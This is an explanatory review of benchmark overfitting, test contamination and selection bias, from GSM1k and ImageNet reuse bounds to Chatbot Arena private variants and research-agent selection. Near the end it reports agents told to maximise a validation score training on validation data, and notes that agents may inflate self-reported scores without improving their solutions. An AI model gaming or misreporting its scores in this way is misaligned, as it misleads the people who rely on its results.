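In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) rebuilt GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They paid people to write new problems without help from a language model, and asked for the same mix of difficulty as in GSM8K, measured by the number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed all the checks and became GSM1k.

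The researchers took more care than those behind the image studies to show that the new test was no harder than the original, GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

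Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, while the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, lost little or none. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of two or three points in one model is weak evidence, but a consistent drop across a whole family is much stronger.

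Zhang and colleagues then checked whether GSM8K's test questions had been in the models' training data. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the questions, assuming that models assign a higher probability to text they were trained on. Models that assigned the questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36, so memorisation seems to be part of the explanation.

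Memorised test questions probably don't explain all of the drops. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest, assigned the old questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability and had hardly any drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or saved many versions of a model during training and kept the one with the best benchmark score. The second practice is post-selection, but it is unlikely to produce the largest drops by itself. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and even for 10,000 versions fixed in advance, the union bound gives a 95% probability that every score is within 7 points of the version's true accuracy.

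A model can also score as well on new problems as on old ones it saw in training. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop on the new problems, and its developers are unlikely to have removed the old problems from the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it was good enough at arithmetic to solve the new problems too. Equal scores therefore show that the old score is accurate, but not that the training data excluded the old problems.

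### Contamination since 2024

In a controlled experiment reported in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained language models on text that contained from zero to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The contaminated models gained accuracy on those problems, but the whole gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. A developer who saw only the scores on the original and altered problems could easily mistake the drop between them for adaptive overfitting.

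Researchers have also found more direct signs of contamination. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a team gave models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, went on to write out other test questions that were not in its input. Over many such runs, it reproduced 80% of GSM8K's test questions exactly, together with their answers. The team then marked every reproduced question as wrong. The model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first to last of the four models tested. (This is a deliberately harsh correction, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway.)

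*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination test on four small models. The test flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K problems, depending on the model. It flagged none in a variant that kept the same wording and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operations. This variant could not have been in the training data.

The closest recent counterpart to the rebuilt image benchmarks is *VeRA*, by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026). They had a language model turn each problem into a small program that generates new versions with different numbers, names or wording and calculates the answers. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the original problems and the new versions. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high school students, and Beyond-AIME is a less widely used set of problems at least as hard.

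| Benchmark | Original problems | Average accuracy on originals | Average accuracy on new versions | Change in points | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 16 of 16 |

Cheng and colleagues argue that the models had become familiar with particular AIME problems. Accuracy barely changed on problems that were well known but easy, or hard but less well known. It fell only on problems that were both hard and well known, and the drop was twice as large for the year whose problems had been public longer. The same pattern appeared when two other language models wrote the new versions.

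This is good evidence that the models were familiar with the original problems, but the size of the drop is less certain. Cheng and colleagues give a 95% interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points for AIME 2024, which reflects only the variation between models. All 16 models were tested on new versions of the same 30 problems, so if a few versions happened to be harder than the originals, every model's score would be lower. Proving contamination would also require access to the training data.

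The method also detects selection bias poorly. Each new version needs the same calculation as the original, so a model that developers chose because it happened to suit those 30 problems would keep much of its advantage on the new versions. Entirely new problems, like those in GSM1k, would expose that advantage.

The rankings also changed more than on the image benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.81, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth to twelfth.

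## Why reuse has usually done less harm than the theory allows

After 1,000 full scores on 10,000 test examples, the worst-case bound allows the final score to be 68 points too high, but years of reuse seem to have inflated scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by a few points at most. Ordinary research differs from this worst case in at least four ways, any or all of which may explain the gap.

### Similar models make the same mistakes

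If two models get exactly the same images right, they also get the same score, so testing both is no riskier than testing one. To see how close real models come to this, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If models with these accuracies had made mistakes independently, the figure would have been only 62%.

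We can convert this agreement into the correlation $\rho$ between two models' scores. For two models that each have error rate $e$ and agree on a share $\eta$ of the images,

$$1-\rho = \frac{1-\eta}{2e(1-e)}$$

The average error rate was 24.4%, which gives a correlation of about 0.59. The expected excess in the best of many scores is then $\sqrt{0.41} \approx 0.64$ times what it would be for independent models, so the models' similarity reduces it by about a third. Shared mistakes are probably also one reason Fregonara and colleagues found smaller gaps than independent scores would produce.

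Similarity also tightens the union bound. If one model's score is close to its population accuracy, a very similar model's score can be far from its own population accuracy only if one model is right on many test images that the other gets wrong, with few cases of the reverse. This is unlikely, so each additional similar model adds little to the probability that at least one score is far off.

Let $N_\eta$ be the number of representative models needed so that every tested model agrees with a representative on at least a share $\eta$ of examples. (The exact definition asks for two representatives, one at least as accurate as the tested model and one at most as accurate.) For values of $\eta$ not too close to 1, Mania and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, no score is off by more than

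$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4N_\eta/\delta)}{n}},\; \sqrt{\frac{32(1-\eta)\ln(4k/\delta)}{n}}\right\}$$

The number of models, $k$, matters less as $\eta$ approaches 1. But the constants are large, so the expression containing $k$ is smaller than the ordinary margin only when $\eta$ is above about 98.4%. Mania and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities for ImageNet numerically. The table shows how many models, fixed in advance, could be tested on 50,000 images with a 95% probability that every score is within one point of its true value.

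| Calculation | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Union bound with Hoeffding's inequality | about 550 |
| Union bound with exact probabilities at 75.6% accuracy | 257,397 |
| The same, allowing for 85% agreement | about 1 million |
| The same, assuming independent mistakes on hard images | about 100 million |

Using exact probabilities helps far more than accounting for the models' similarity, unless we accept the assumption in the last row. This assumption is that every model gets the easy images right and that the models' mistakes on the remaining, hard images are independent. To fit the measured accuracy and agreement, about 65% of the images would have to be easy, but all 66 models were right on only 27.8%. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption isn't exactly true, but they think the real number is probably even larger, because the models also share mistakes on hard images.

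A fourfold increase in the number of models doesn't make up for even one full score under adaptive reuse, because each such score on 50,000 images can multiply the number of models a developer might build next by up to 50,001. Mania and colleagues prove a better bound for adaptive searches, but it requires a small set of representatives for all the models the developer might have built, including those that other scores would have led to.

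Mania and colleagues did find high similarity within one adaptive search, in which a program designed networks for CIFAR-10. Twenty randomly chosen designs agreed on 97.5% of the images, which allows about ten times as many models to be tested as the ordinary union bound does. Most of this agreement reflects the designs' high accuracy. They averaged 96.8%, so they would have agreed on about 94% of the images even if their mistakes had been independent. The correlation between their mistakes is again about 0.6. Mania and colleagues do not establish why the models are so similar or whether this also holds outside image classification.

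### Many classes make labels harder to exploit

The majority vote combines small chance gains from random labellings, and these gains are smaller when a test has many classes. On 50,000 yes-or-no questions, a random labelling's score has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. On the same number of questions with 1,000 equally common classes, a random labelling is right only 0.1% of the time, and the standard error is 0.014 points.

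Feldman and colleagues considered a developer who knows nothing about the labels of a test set with $m$ equally likely classes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they proved that after $k$ queries the developer's best score can exceed the $1/m$ expected from guessing by at most the order of

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{mn}},\; \frac{k}{n}\right\}$$

The proof again counts the possible sequences of scores, but replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one that is tighter when correct guesses are rare. Up to about $n/m$ queries, the number of queries needed for a given gain grows in proportion to the number of classes. This is more protection than we might expect, since naming one of 1,000 classes takes only ten bits. After that point, each query can add roughly one correct answer, however many classes there are. CIFAR-10 reaches this point after about 1,000 queries but ImageNet after only about 50,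 so ImageNet's 1,000 classes protect it less than the square root suggests.

Feldman and colleagues' own efficient attack achieved a smaller gain, of order $\sqrt{k/(m^2n)}$, so it was unclear whether the number of queries had to grow with $m$ or with $m^2$. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) settled this with efficient attacks that match the upper limit up to logarithmic factors. In the one-query version, the developer labels every example as class 1, then submits those labels again if the score is at least $1/m$ and otherwise labels everything as class 2. With more queries, the developer does much the same for separate groups of examples.

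Real developers know a lot about the labels before they submit anything. Feldman and colleagues tested how much this helps by attacking ImageNet with a network that was already 75.1% accurate. They used about 5,200 queries in three versions of the attack:

- Using the network's predicted probabilities as a starting point raised the score by 0.42 points.
- Changing only the answers to the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident raised it by 1.44 points.
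- Choosing only between the network's two most likely classes for those images raised it by 3.0 points.

In the last version, the developer has in effect reduced 50,000 images with 1,000 classes to 10,000 images with two. The gain is still modest for thousands of queries made solely to raise the score. On 50,000 yes-or-no questions, a majority vote over the same number of random labellings would score about 10 points above guessing. But the number of classes cannot explain why tuning also did limited damage on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, which have only two classes.

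### Researchers make limited use of old scores

The worst-case analyst can use any earlier score to choose the next query. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) instead describe an analyst by a state $h_t$ that holds everything the analyst has retained so far. Each answer $a_t$ updates the state by a rule, $h_{t+1} = \psi_t(h_t, a_t)$, and the analyst chooses the next query using only this state.

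What they call a progressive analyst gives more weight to recent answers. If two such analysts are in different states and receive the same answer, the distance between their states shrinks at least by a factor $\lambda$, which is less than 1:

$$\|\psi_t(h,a) - \psi_t(h',a)\| \;\le\; \lambda\,\|h-h'\|$$

The influence of an answer therefore shrinks by this factor at every later step. Zrnic and Hardt also assume that the analyst stores the state with limited precision, as computers do and as people do when they remember only the first few digits of a score. An answer then stops having any effect after some number of steps, $K$, so to bound the error of the next query we only have to count the possible sequences of the last $K$ answers. After $t$ queries, the error is of order $\sqrt{K\ln t/n}$, up to logarithmic factors in $n$, so it grows very slowly with $t$.

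The protection depends heavily on $\lambda$. Apart from constants, $K$ is $\ln(1/(1-\lambda))/\ln(1/\lambda)$, which is 1 for $\lambda = 0.5$, about 22 for 0.9 and about 458 for 0.99. An analyst with a long memory can therefore still cause a lot of harm. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for conservative analysts, who rely on early answers and react less and less to new ones, as a training program does when it takes ever smaller steps. Their guarantee assumes the data holder adds noise to the answers, which the holders of ordinary benchmarks don't do.

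Forgetting old scores is not enough to protect a test set. Zrnic and Hardt show that an analyst who sees only the most recent queries and answers can overfit as much as one who sees them all, since a query can carry information about earlier answers. Machine learning researchers often pass information forward in this way without meaning to, as when a team forgets every old score but builds its next model from the parts that scored best in earlier comparisons. Without the limited precision, even progressive analysts can overfit as much as any others. Zrnic and Hardt did not estimate $\lambda$ for real researchers, so their theorems show how limited memory could protect a test set but not how much it has done so in practice.

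### Successful methods have short descriptions

A developer may see thousands of scores, but only some of that information ends up in the final model. Suppose we can describe the model in $b$ bits to someone who knows nothing about the test set. There are only $2^b$ such descriptions, so we can apply the union bound to all the models they could produce. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's score then satisfies

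$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

however the developer found it. This seems useless for networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, point out that a paper doesn't have to list those numbers. Readers can train the network again from a description of the method, with different random starting weights, and should get about the same accuracy.

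How long the description must be depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created, then fell asleep like Rip van Winkle. Researchers can tell this referee to "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum, a way of smoothing the training steps, was already familiar. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, appeared later and may have become popular partly because it did well on the same test images. They therefore have to spell it out, using about 100 bits.

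Arora and Zhang wrote descriptions of two well-known ImageNet networks and measured their length in bits, counting either one bit per letter of English or ten bits per word. The table reports top-5 error, which is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Error on the 50,000 validation images | Length of description | Upper limit on population error |
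|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 1,032 bits | 7.39% to 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 980 bits | 8.08% to 10.35% |

These limits are tighter than those from the formula above because they use the fact that errors are rare. The shorter descriptions rely on the referee also knowing AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition. This is debatable because, although AlexNet's creators say they developed it on the 2010 competition's data, they also entered a variant in 2012.

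One full score on 50,000 images carries at most 15.6 bits. By this count, ResNet-152 contains no more information about the test images than 27 to 66 full scores could reveal, although researchers had seen many more scores than that. This is a much better guarantee than one based on counting queries. But it still allows ResNet-152's true error to be 65% higher than its measured error in the best case and more than twice as high in the worst. We also can't use it to determine which of the two networks is better, because their measured errors are only 0.8 points apart.

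Arora and Zhang call the explanation that researchers have short memories "ultimately untestable", and they note that Feldman and colleagues' theorem concerns an unnatural distribution of labels. They also say that Mania and colleagues' assumption of independent mistakes is hard to verify, but this affects only the figure of 100 million models. Their own explanation is also hard to verify, because it relies on a hypothetical referee who knows nothing of the field's work since 2012.

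### A test with research agents

AI agents come closer to Arora and Zhang's referee than people do, because a fresh copy of an agent knows nothing about an earlier copy's experiments. Bertran and colleagues used this to test whether successful methods really have short descriptions. Their agents were copies of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, that could write and run code. The eight tasks included predicting incomes from census data, classifying film reviews, recognising images and training a small language model. For each task, the procedure had three steps:

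1. An explorer trained one model after another and saw each model's score on a validation set, but not the validation examples. The longest runs took several hundred attempts.
2. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a compressor read the records and described the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A reproducer received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It trained a model, and the researchers measured that model on the validation set.

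The explorers reached 41 new best scores. The reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, in 38 of these cases with 32 tokens and in 38 with 64. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. With an empty prompt, which Bertran and colleagues also tried on six tasks, the reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts did carry useful information.

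They looked more closely at the language-modelling task, where the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices. Prompts of 16 tokens worked as well as longer ones, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens, which left no room for settings such as the number of examples per training step.

The 5% margin is generous. A reproducer with 89.3% accuracy counts as matching an explorer with 94%, although it makes almost 80% more mistakes. Most of the selection biases measured on real benchmarks are smaller than this gap, so a successful reproduction doesn't rule them out. The formal guarantee is also weak. If the agent's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token prompt and 5,000 validation examples is about 20 points, and it applies only to the reproducer's model. The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout throughout the runs, on all eight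 tasks, which is better evidence that they didn't overfit.

Bertran and colleagues also tested explorers that received only a single bit after each attempt, showing whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. Over three runs per task, these explorers did as well on the separate holdout as explorers given full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. The exact scores apparently helped little, perhaps because the changes that mattered were large enough to show up as clear improvements. One-bit feedback also lets researchers calculate a confidence bound for the explorer's own model.

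### When the agents were told to maximise the score

If an explorer's advantage comes from peculiarities of the validation set, a reproducer without that set should lose the advantage. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told new explorers to maximise the validation score by any means and gave them the validation examples with their labels. On several tasks they also made overfitting easier. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong.

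The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on the separate holdout. At all 38, the reproducers, now with prompts of up to 128 tokens, fell short of the explorer's validation score by more than 5%. They fell short by that much at only 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so the method detected every case of severe overfitting, with false positives at 9% of the remaining checkpoints.

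This is a less direct test of description length than it seems. The explorers had trained on the validation examples, which is contamination rather than overfitting through repeated scores. The reproducers didn't have those examples and were instructed to ignore any advice to use validation data. A much longer prompt could therefore have failed too, unless it included the examples themselves. Bertran and colleagues say they did not try to model every subtle form of overuse. A harder test would use an explorer that sees only scores and overfits by combining many models that each score slightly better by chance. A majority vote of 1,000 random labellings needs one bit per labelling to record its sign, and those 1,000 bits could in principle fit into 64 tokens.

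Unlike Rip van Winkle, Claude Opus learned from text written long after CIFAR-10 and ImageNet appeared, so a short prompt to the agents can refer to methods that became popular because they did well on those benchmarks. The researchers also made the validation set and the separate holdout for these two tasks from the old public test images. If the popular methods already suited those images, both scores would be too high and the gap between them would stay small.

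Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have memorised validation data. They argue against this, pointing out that the explorers needed many attempts to improve and that very short prompts worked badly. They also recommend repeating the experiment on data collected after the model's training ended. The gene-expression task partly avoids the problem because its data were artificial, and the reproducers succeeded there at all four checkpoints.

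### Honest search and a single score

Only the limit from the number of classes applies to someone who sets out to exploit the test set, and it weakens as that person learns more about the labels. The other explanations depend on how people usually do research. Someone exploiting the test set can submit random labellings, which share no more mistakes than chance would produce, and combine them by majority vote. The vote gives old scores as much weight as new ones, and its description grows with every labelling it includes. An honest developer could also lose these protections during an ordinary search by using a program that stores every score and combines hundreds of models.

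Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers are also protected because they respond mainly to clear improvements over the best result so far. The success of one-bit feedback fits this idea. But the protection depends on agreement about what counts as best. A benchmark that measures accuracy, cost and safety separately can have a different leader for each way of weighting them, and Allouah and Duchi show that the protection weakens as the number of criteria grows. Bertran and colleagues used only one score for each of their eight tasks.

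## Selection in chatbot leaderboards and automated research agents

A company about to release a chatbot usually has several finished variants to choose from. A research agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run machine-learning code, may try hundreds of candidate solutions before it submits one. In both cases, the public sees the winner's score but not how many candidates were rejected. Selection biases the scores differently in the two settings, because a chatbot leaderboard can collect new data for each variant, while an agent usually scores all its candidates on the same limited set of validation examples.

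### Scores from votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and now goes by the name Arena, type in a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site had collected about three million votes by 2025. It converts them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method that also rates players in sports and online games. Each chatbot $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and the probability that a voter prefers it to chatbot $j$ is

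$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}$$

Arena finds the strengths that best fit the votes and rescales them so that one unit of $\beta$ equals $400/\ln 10 \approx 174$ points. On this scale, a chatbot should win 64% of its contests against one scoring 100 points lower, and 51.4% against one scoring 10 points lower.

A chatbot's true score is the one it would get from an endless supply of votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, calculate how far a measured score is likely to be from it. After $n$ votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of $\beta$ is $2/\sqrt n$, which is about $347/\sqrt n$ points. This gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. (The calculation ignores ties and any uncertainty about the opponents' strengths.)

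Unlike a fixed test set, Arena collects new votes for each variant, even when a company has studied the results of one variant before building the next. Hoeffding's inequality therefore still applies to each score, apart from complications such as repeated prompts. The bias comes from picking the highest score, so it grows slowly with the number of variants. The majority-vote attack has no fixed set of answers to exploit.

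But separate votes also remove the protection that comes from similar models making the same mistakes on a shared test set. On Arena, even two copies of the same model are tested with different prompts, opponents and voters.

### Private variants before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues investigated how companies used Arena to test unreleased models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 pairings from the site and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 language models, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

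These counts depend on chatbots' descriptions of themselves, which can be wrong. Several experimental models from Arena's own team answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers could not identify 14 others.

A company could withdraw its private variants and publish only the score of the one it preferred. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 variants before releasing a model that ranked second. Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores, so they could not measure how much selection had raised the published one. The number of variants also does not prove that the company chose among them by their Arena scores. If all 27 were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average.

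To measure the noise, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The confidence intervals extended roughly 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 11 points. With that much noise, the scores of two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable.

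LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the intervals overlap and that the difference between the scores is ordinary noise. This is correct, but ordinary noise causes the winner's curse. A company that always published the higher of two such scores would overstate its model's score by about 6 points on average. That can move the model up a place or two on a leaderboard where four models are within 17 points of each other.

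Singh and colleagues also submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which did well on different internal tests. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Based on the reported intervals, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably not all noise.

### Lucky variants and better variants

The main dispute is over a simulation of how much a company can gain by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and appendix. The conference abstract doesn't give a figure.

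LMArena replied that the gain depends on a variance that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. We can check this by calculating the spread of scores that a given gain requires. For the best of 20 scores to be 50 points above average, their standard deviation must be about 27 points. For the best of 10 to be 100 points above average, it must be about 65. Noise after 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, so nearly all of the simulated gain comes from assumed differences in quality between the variants.

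*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, objects that the simulation mixes up these two sources of variation, and argues that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena's estimate, which covers only the noise, is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The two sides disagree much less about noise than about the headline figure. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues also consider 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and estimate the excess at 17.7 points. They use the limit $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$, which is somewhat too high for 50 variants; the exact average is 14.3 points, close to LMArena's 11.

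The formulas for models of unequal quality separate the two effects. The table shows the results, in Arena points, for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Spread of the variants' true scores | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 47.2 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

Singh and colleagues use a 20-point spread among variants as a realistic example, and warn that the resulting bias would remain even with unlimited votes. But the lead that remained would reflect real differences between the variants. As the variants differ more, the winner's lead grows and the error in its published score shrinks. LMArena's criticism is right on this point. A large gain from private testing would mostly mean that the company had found a variant that voters prefer.

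### A real advantage can still be unfair

Even a gain that is entirely real can mislead someone comparing companies. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, A and B. Family B was slightly better on average, but its developer could submit only one model, while the developer of family A could test several and publish the best. Family A ranked higher. That ranking may correctly show which of the two published chatbots voters prefer, but it is an unfair test of which developer builds better models, because family B might also have contained an unusually good variant that nobody tested.

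LMArena denies that it favoured anyone. It says that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and inferred that only some providers knew about the option. Their sample shows who used private testing but is weaker evidence about who was allowed to use it.

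A variant can also win votes on Arena without being better for other purposes. Testing more variants brings a company more of the site's prompts, which it can use for training. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In the five months that Singh and colleagues examined, 17% to 27% of each month's prompts exactly matched another prompt from the same month.

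To estimate the value of training on Arena data, "The Leaderboard Illusion" compares three versions of a model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mixture taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 test prompts in the style of Arena, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the largest share. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where accuracy was 66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. LMArena points out that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure what human voters would do. It is still good evidence that training can fit a model to this kind of prompt without improving its general knowledge.

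More votes cannot correct for this sort of specialisation. They give a more accurate estimate of what Arena's visitors prefer, but a company's customers may ask different questions.

### Fresh votes and the current rules

New votes do remove the noise bias, because they had no part in the choice of variant. How quickly depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose a company picks the best of 27 equally good variants after 1,000 votes each, so that the winner's score is 22 points too high on average. If the score then includes both old and new votes, $m$ new votes reduce the average excess to roughly

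$$22 \times \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000+m} \text{ points}$$

which is 11 points after 1,000 new votes and 2.2 points after 9,000. If Arena instead discarded the old votes at release, the new score would have no selection bias from the start, though it would be noisy for a while.

Arena used to publish the score of a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A launch-day score could therefore be based on the same votes the company had used to choose the model. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, such scores would be labelled "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

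Arena's policy has since changed again. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on 30 April 2026, lets every provider test multiple variants before release, subject to the system's constraints. Each variant runs anonymously until it has at least 1,000 votes or the provider withdraws it. Arena then shares the result privately with the provider and removes the variant. If the provider later releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. The preliminary label now applies regardless of how many variants the provider tested.

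The policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the earlier ones still count. It also doesn't limit the number of variants or require providers to publish the scores of the variants they don't select. Singh and colleagues had asked for both a limit, suggesting a maximum of three variants at a time, and a disclosure requirement. Discarding the earlier votes would address the noise bias as well as publishing every score would, but readers comparing developers would still need to know how many variants each had tried.

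The policy does address another problem that Singh and colleagues raised, that the model on the leaderboard might not be the one the public can use. A provider that wants a score before the full public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the released one. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

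Companies rarely disclose how many variants they tested, so readers can't simply subtract the bias. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many variants a company could have tested before its lead over a rival stopped being good evidence. They study ordinary benchmarks, where all models answer the same questions, and take their example of 27 variants from Arena.

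Let $\rho_w$ be the correlation between the scores of any two of the company's variants, and $\rho_b$ the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. We measure scores in units of their standard error. If no variant is truly better than the rival, a large lead is most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the rival. In that case, the chance that none of the $k$ variants leads by more than $m$ is

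$$P(\text{no lead above } m) = E\Big[\Phi\big((m-G)/s\big)^k\Big], \qquad s^2 = 1-\rho_w$$

Here $G$ is the part of the lead shared by all the variants, including the rival's good or bad luck. It averages zero and has variance $1+\rho_w-2\rho_b$, and $E$ is the average over $G$. The typical size of the noise specific to each variant is $s$, and $\Phi$ is again the fraction of a standard bell curve below a given value. The $k$th power appears because the variants' leads are independent once we fix $G$.

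With a single variant, chance produces a lead of more than about 1.64 standard errors only 5% of the time. Yang and Chen find that 27 variants with $\rho_b = 0.5$ require the same lead as between 5 and 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the variants are. This raises the 5% threshold to between roughly 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors.

They then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. Of 394 leads of one model over the next, 391 were too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested hidden variants. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. Hidden selection could therefore change the verdict only on the other three. For example, the third-placed model's lead stops being convincing if the developer chose that model from three or more variants.

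Similarity between variants may protect a benchmark less than it appears to. Yang and Chen compared variants of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on two tests, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. Across the pooled questions, the correlation between two variants' results was typically about 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, and the average of a small benchmark is noisier, so GSM8K produced about 91% of the noise in the combined score. The variants also agreed much less on GSM8K, so the correlation between their combined scores was only 0.46.

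The excess in the best of many scores is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so it is more than twice as large at a correlation of 0.46 as at 0.90. Someone who measured similarity question by question would badly underestimate the excess. The result depends on what counts as a random draw. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the sample, the correlation between combined scores rose to 0.92.

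These calculations assume that the company fixed its set of variants without using feedback from the benchmark. Yang and Chen explicitly exclude variants that developers design in response to benchmark scores, but research agents normally design their variants this way.

### Research agents that choose their own winner

MLE-bench tests research agents on past Kaggle competitions. An agent writes a program that trains a model. The agent then checks the model on validation data and modifies or replaces the program. After a fixed time, it submits one solution, and it earns a medal if that solution would have won at least bronze on the competition's leaderboard.

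*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Toledo and colleagues of how well agents choose which solution to submit. The study compared the usual choice by validation score with an "oracle" that chose by test score. The oracle raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had often found a medal-winning solution but submitted a different one.

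The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better choice among the same candidates could have gained, not a measure of how much the agents had overfitted. An oracle that picks the highest test score also benefits from luck on the test set, as did the test-tuned CIFAR-10 models of Fregonara and colleagues, whose advantage disappeared on new images. The real loss from choosing by validation score was therefore probably smaller.

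Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe several ways in which validation scores can mislead an agent:

- The agent may report its own score and find ways to raise it without improving the solution.
- The search may use the same validation examples to decide what to try next and to choose the final winner.
- A bug in the agent's code may inflate a score, or the system may read the wrong number from the program's output.
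- Candidates may use different random splits of the data, and a mediocre one may get an easy split.

Searching for the highest score makes bugs much more harmful than in a single experiment. Suppose one candidate in a hundred has a bug that adds ten points to its validation score. An agent that tries 200 candidates has an 87% chance of producing at least one with such a bug, and it will probably choose a buggy candidate if real improvements are smaller than ten points. The bell-curve formulas would not predict this error.

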